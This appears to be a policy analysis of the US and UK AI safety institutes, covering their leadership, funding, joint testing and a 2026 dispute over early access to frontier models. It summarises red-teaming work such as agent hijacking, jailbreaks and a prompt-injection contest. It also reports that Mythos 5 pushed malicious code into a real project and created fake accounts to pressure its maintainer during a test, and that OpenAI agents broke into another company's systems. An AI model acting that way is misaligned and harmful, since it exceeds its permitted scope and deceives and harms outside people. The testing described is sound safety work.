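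Arvind Raman has been acting director of CAISI since Fall left, while also running NIST, one of the country's oldest physical science laboratories. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had taken office at NIST only on 30 June (NIST, 2026). *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he promised at a Senate hearing in March to deliver on the administration's AI Action Plan and "enable an era of maximum American innovation". That plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks, on subjects from measurement science to global competition, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*.

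AISI's leadership has also changed, though in a more orderly way. Henry de Zoete, who advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister, was its director by early September 2026 and signed the November letter with Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer and as the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September, but stayed on as vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the move to personal circumstances. It says a new prime ministerial adviser will be appointed but names no successor as chief technology officer. The chief scientist in 2025 was Geoffrey Irving, previously a safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

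### Money, staff and legal powers

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget according to the Associated Press. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some of them senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Associated Press called CAISI "tiny" and reported that it had lost staff. The United States therefore has most of the leading developers but much the smaller testing body. CAISI can draw on the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies, with which it must coordinate, so its budget understates what the American government could bring to a test. But British evaluators who want to repeat an experiment or compare software still depend on CAISI's small staff.

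Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and AISI, a directorate of a government department, has no statutory testing powers. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI. The institute had no legal means of demanding it. A company that chooses to cooperate may explain its systems more freely than one under compulsion, but voluntary access leaves the most important decision, whether to hand over a model, to the company being tested or to a government that can pressure it.

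British politicians have started to question this arrangement. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a parliamentary correspondent asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories. His proposal was one of four principles meant to start an international conversation, and it gave AISI no new power.

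The institutes' legal basis is also weak. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has called for a law that would make CAISI a permanent part of NIST. Without such a law, an administration can rename or redirect the centre by announcement, as the current one has done twice. Parliament also has limited influence over AISI. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

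Turnover matters because the deal gives the partnership little support beyond the people running it. A joint project needs someone on each side who wants it and has the authority to approve it. Between April and July 2026, British officials would have had to deal with three successive heads of CAISI. Technical staff can keep a project going during such changes, since they share the code and test results, but they may be unable to promise staff time or decide what information they can send abroad. Raman's rank could help, because a NIST director can commit more of the agency's resources than Fall could, if CAISI gets enough of the director's attention.

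Burns's removal is relevant to the planned staff exchange because few people have tested frontier models from the inside, and many of them have worked for one of a handful of companies. If the Washington Post's account is right, someone can lose a senior post at CAISI because they used to work at a particular company. A British evaluator who once worked at Anthropic might reasonably wonder whether they would be accepted for a secondment to Washington, although there are no reports of anyone being turned away.

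CAISI's independence is also in question. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some critics fear that White House officials could soften CAISI's findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. The arrangement might get AISI quicker decisions, but it would also tie its technical relationship with CAISI more closely to whatever else the White House wanted from Britain at the time.

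## What the institutes have done together and who controls access to models

Most published work involving both CAISI and AISI predates the deal, so it is better evidence of what the partnership can do than of what the deal added.

### Joint testing before the deal

In late 2024 CAISI and AISI tested two American models together before release: OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assessed the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. o1 solved 18 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (45%), while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 14 (35%).

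The two institutes also belong to an international network of similar bodies, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean staff led its first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and whether it invented things that were not in a text it had been given. Small differences in method affected the scores. The deal's language on metrology addresses this problem.

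By 2025 much of the work consisted of testing developers' safeguards by attacking them. OpenAI described its part in this work in the post it published six days before the signing. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser and other software on a user's behalf. It used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product after release. It found two previously unknown security flaws that looked harmless at first because other defences blocked them. When CAISI combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI, the attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate users on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

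AISI worked on the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of those safeguards and a version of the model that does not refuse requests. With this access, a tester can tell whether an attack failed because the model refused, a separate filter caught it, or the model did not know the answer. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

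Anthropic gave both institutes repeated access to its classifiers, which are filters that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The government testers found an attack method general enough that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of blocking only that method. The accounts of this work come mainly from the companies and do not include comparable before-and-after figures showing how much harder the systems became to attack.

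The other shared asset is AISI's Inspect software, which AISI released in May 2024, before the deal. A test written in Inspect has a set of problems, a "solver" that contains the prompts and tools the model receives, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. Because all of this is in code, a second laboratory can run exactly the same test or change only the prompt.

### What followed the signing

The tests that NIST praised a week after the signing were already complete, and neither institute appears to have credited any later test to the deal.

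Both institutes supported a public competition run by Gray Swan, an American AI security company. More than 400 people tried to make AI agents obey instructions hidden in material the agents had to read. According to findings published in 2026, participants succeeded at least once against each of the 13 frontier models, although some models resisted far better than others. In December 2025, the international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. A wider group of governments chose the new name. It resembles the deal's language, but there is no sign that the deal prompted it.

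The institutes' other published tests of American models in 2026 look more like separate work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May CAISI had new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that a spokesperson said its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI reflected updated terms. In June AISI tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

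Neither institute has announced a staff exchange or a joint technical standard under the clause. The United States suspended the deal less than three months after signing it, so the institutes had little time for either.

### How AISI lost early access and regained it

The White House had started to control who could use new models some months before it turned to AISI. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the Commerce Department worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. The same month two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and Michael Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked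 an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

By July, both companies needed the government to approve the lists of partners that got early access to their most powerful cybersecurity models. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the Financial Times reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic wrote that only some US organisations had access to the model and that the company was working with the American government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

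Anthropic explains that Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1, but with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. AISI could therefore use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but this would be a poor substitute for a capability test. If Fable refuses to write an attack program, the tester learns something about its safeguards but much less about whether the model could have written the program.

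*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the news caused concern in the British government and inside AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models. The Cabinet Office replied publicly that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies.

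It was not yet clear that the White House was responsible for AISI's lack of early access to Mythos 5.1. Ticong mentions that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations, and AISI had paused its own riskiest ones after a serious incident in July. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that during a cyber test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. The pauses might explain a missing cyber test, but not why AISI got no early access at all. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that AISI was also still testing other new models, including OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release on 3 September.

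On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the United States had tested them. It cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Stan reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

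It is uncertain which models the request covered. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took it to include Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. If so, AISI had missed only the period before release and could already use the ordinary versions by the time Politico published.

The date of the request is also unclear. The administration official told Politico that American policy had been to review every new frontier model first. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra, unless American agencies had finished reviewing Astra early or OpenAI had not followed the same procedure as Anthropic.

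On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. The change restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The interruption is commonly said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. For Anthropic's models, it lasted about 40 days, counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

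The reversal allowed American companies to share their models but did not require them to. Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, said it let developers cooperate with Britain "without running afoul of" the administration. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four weeks after the reversal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes work that the model did for the company's engineers before release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the model's system card, a document on its testing and risks, includes a report by the American evaluator METR. It is unclear whether AISI also had the model before release.

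### The argument over who tests first

The official told Politico that testing came first in the United States because the developers are "American companies" and because the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the developers shared the models with partners.

The second reason has some merit. If a new model can find serious flaws in software that government departments use, American agencies that have it two weeks before anyone else can look for those flaws and repair them. Each additional organisation that holds the model is also another place where someone could steal or misuse it. AISI's July incident shows that a testing body can itself cause trouble, although the official did not give that as a reason. By 1 October AISI had tightened its agents' internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's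 *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

But British departments also need time to repair their systems, and an American review gives them no head start. Some repairs would help both countries because they use much of the same commercial software, but flaws in systems that only Whitehall uses would remain unrepaired. Butcher reported that Geoffrey Irving, by then AISI's former chief scientist, said in October that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If Irving is right, withholding a model from AISI removes one place it could be stolen from, but the greater risk of theft from the company remains.

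Early access also lets a second team find weaknesses that the first team missed, while the developer can still fix them. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of weaknesses by testing frontier models before release.

The June test of Fable 5 shows how much AISI's findings depend on testing time. Within a few hours, AISI had found a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards, that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended the method to tasks in which the model takes several steps and uses tools, which was a more serious finding. It did not get the model to complete long malicious tasks from beginning to end, but another week of testing might have shown whether that was possible. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reported that AISI called the results interim and the testing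 window compressed, and warned against treating the time taken as a measure of how strong the safeguards were.

The timing of Britain's access to a model matters because an American review that comes first leaves AISI less time to test before launch, unless the developer delays the release. If a company finishes a model 14 days before launch and the American review takes ten days, AISI has four. If both institutes start on the first day, as they could under the 2024 form of joint testing, each has all 14 days and they can compare results during testing.

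### Who controls access

When the request came, AISI had no legal power to demand the models, and the deal did not promise it access. The closest thing to a commitment was the sentence about sharing access in AISI's 2024 notice.

The clause also covers only the two testing bodies, not the Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly made the request. Good relations between those bodies are of limited use if a White House office can decide separately which models AISI may see.

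CAISI's part in the dispute is unknown. Kelly reported that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to American organisations similar to AISI. CAISI would be an obvious candidate because of its updated agreement with Anthropic, and it would also be a natural choice to carry out the American review. Neither point shows that CAISI asked for British testers to wait, or that anyone consulted it. If CAISI did have the models first, its staff would have been in an awkward position, because they could have learned about dangerous capabilities that their British partners were not yet allowed to examine.

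Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain would need legislation to let AISI compel access. Parliament could, for example, make testing by AISI a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. Such a law would put pressure on companies that want British customers, but it could not force an American company to break an American export restriction, and the company could leave Britain out of a launch instead. The law would therefore work best when a developer is reluctant to give access, but in September the obstacle was apparently a government.

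### Working with less privileged access

On 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership dating from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out plans for compatible technical standards, regular exchanges on evaluation methods and closer information sharing, with sensitive reports going through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The two countries will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The American clause has much of the same content, but not the information sharing or the coordinated evaluations.

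The renewal may not be a response to Washington, although its timing suggests one, because governments usually need more than a few weeks to negotiate such a text and the partnership already existed. Canada cannot replace what AISI lost in September, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, but it can help with methods. A British–Canadian standard would still be useful if American cooperation stopped again.

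Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access to models. They suggest that it help build up Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that check AI systems for customers. AISI could develop Inspect into the industry's standard software and help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure such as power and transport. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing bodies, could then approve the firms that meet those requirements. They also propose that AISI work with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, on long-term research into how to verify claims about AI systems and how to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

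These jobs suit an institute with uncertain access, because an assurance firm can usually test the released product its customer intends to buy. They would also give AISI influence that the White House could not remove by asking two companies. However, Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that AISI would need a political decision to widen its remit before it could take on the assurance role. Its technical staff would also have less time for frontier tests if they took on accreditation. And by testing released products, AISI could not warn ministers about a dangerous capability before the public, or an attacker, has it.
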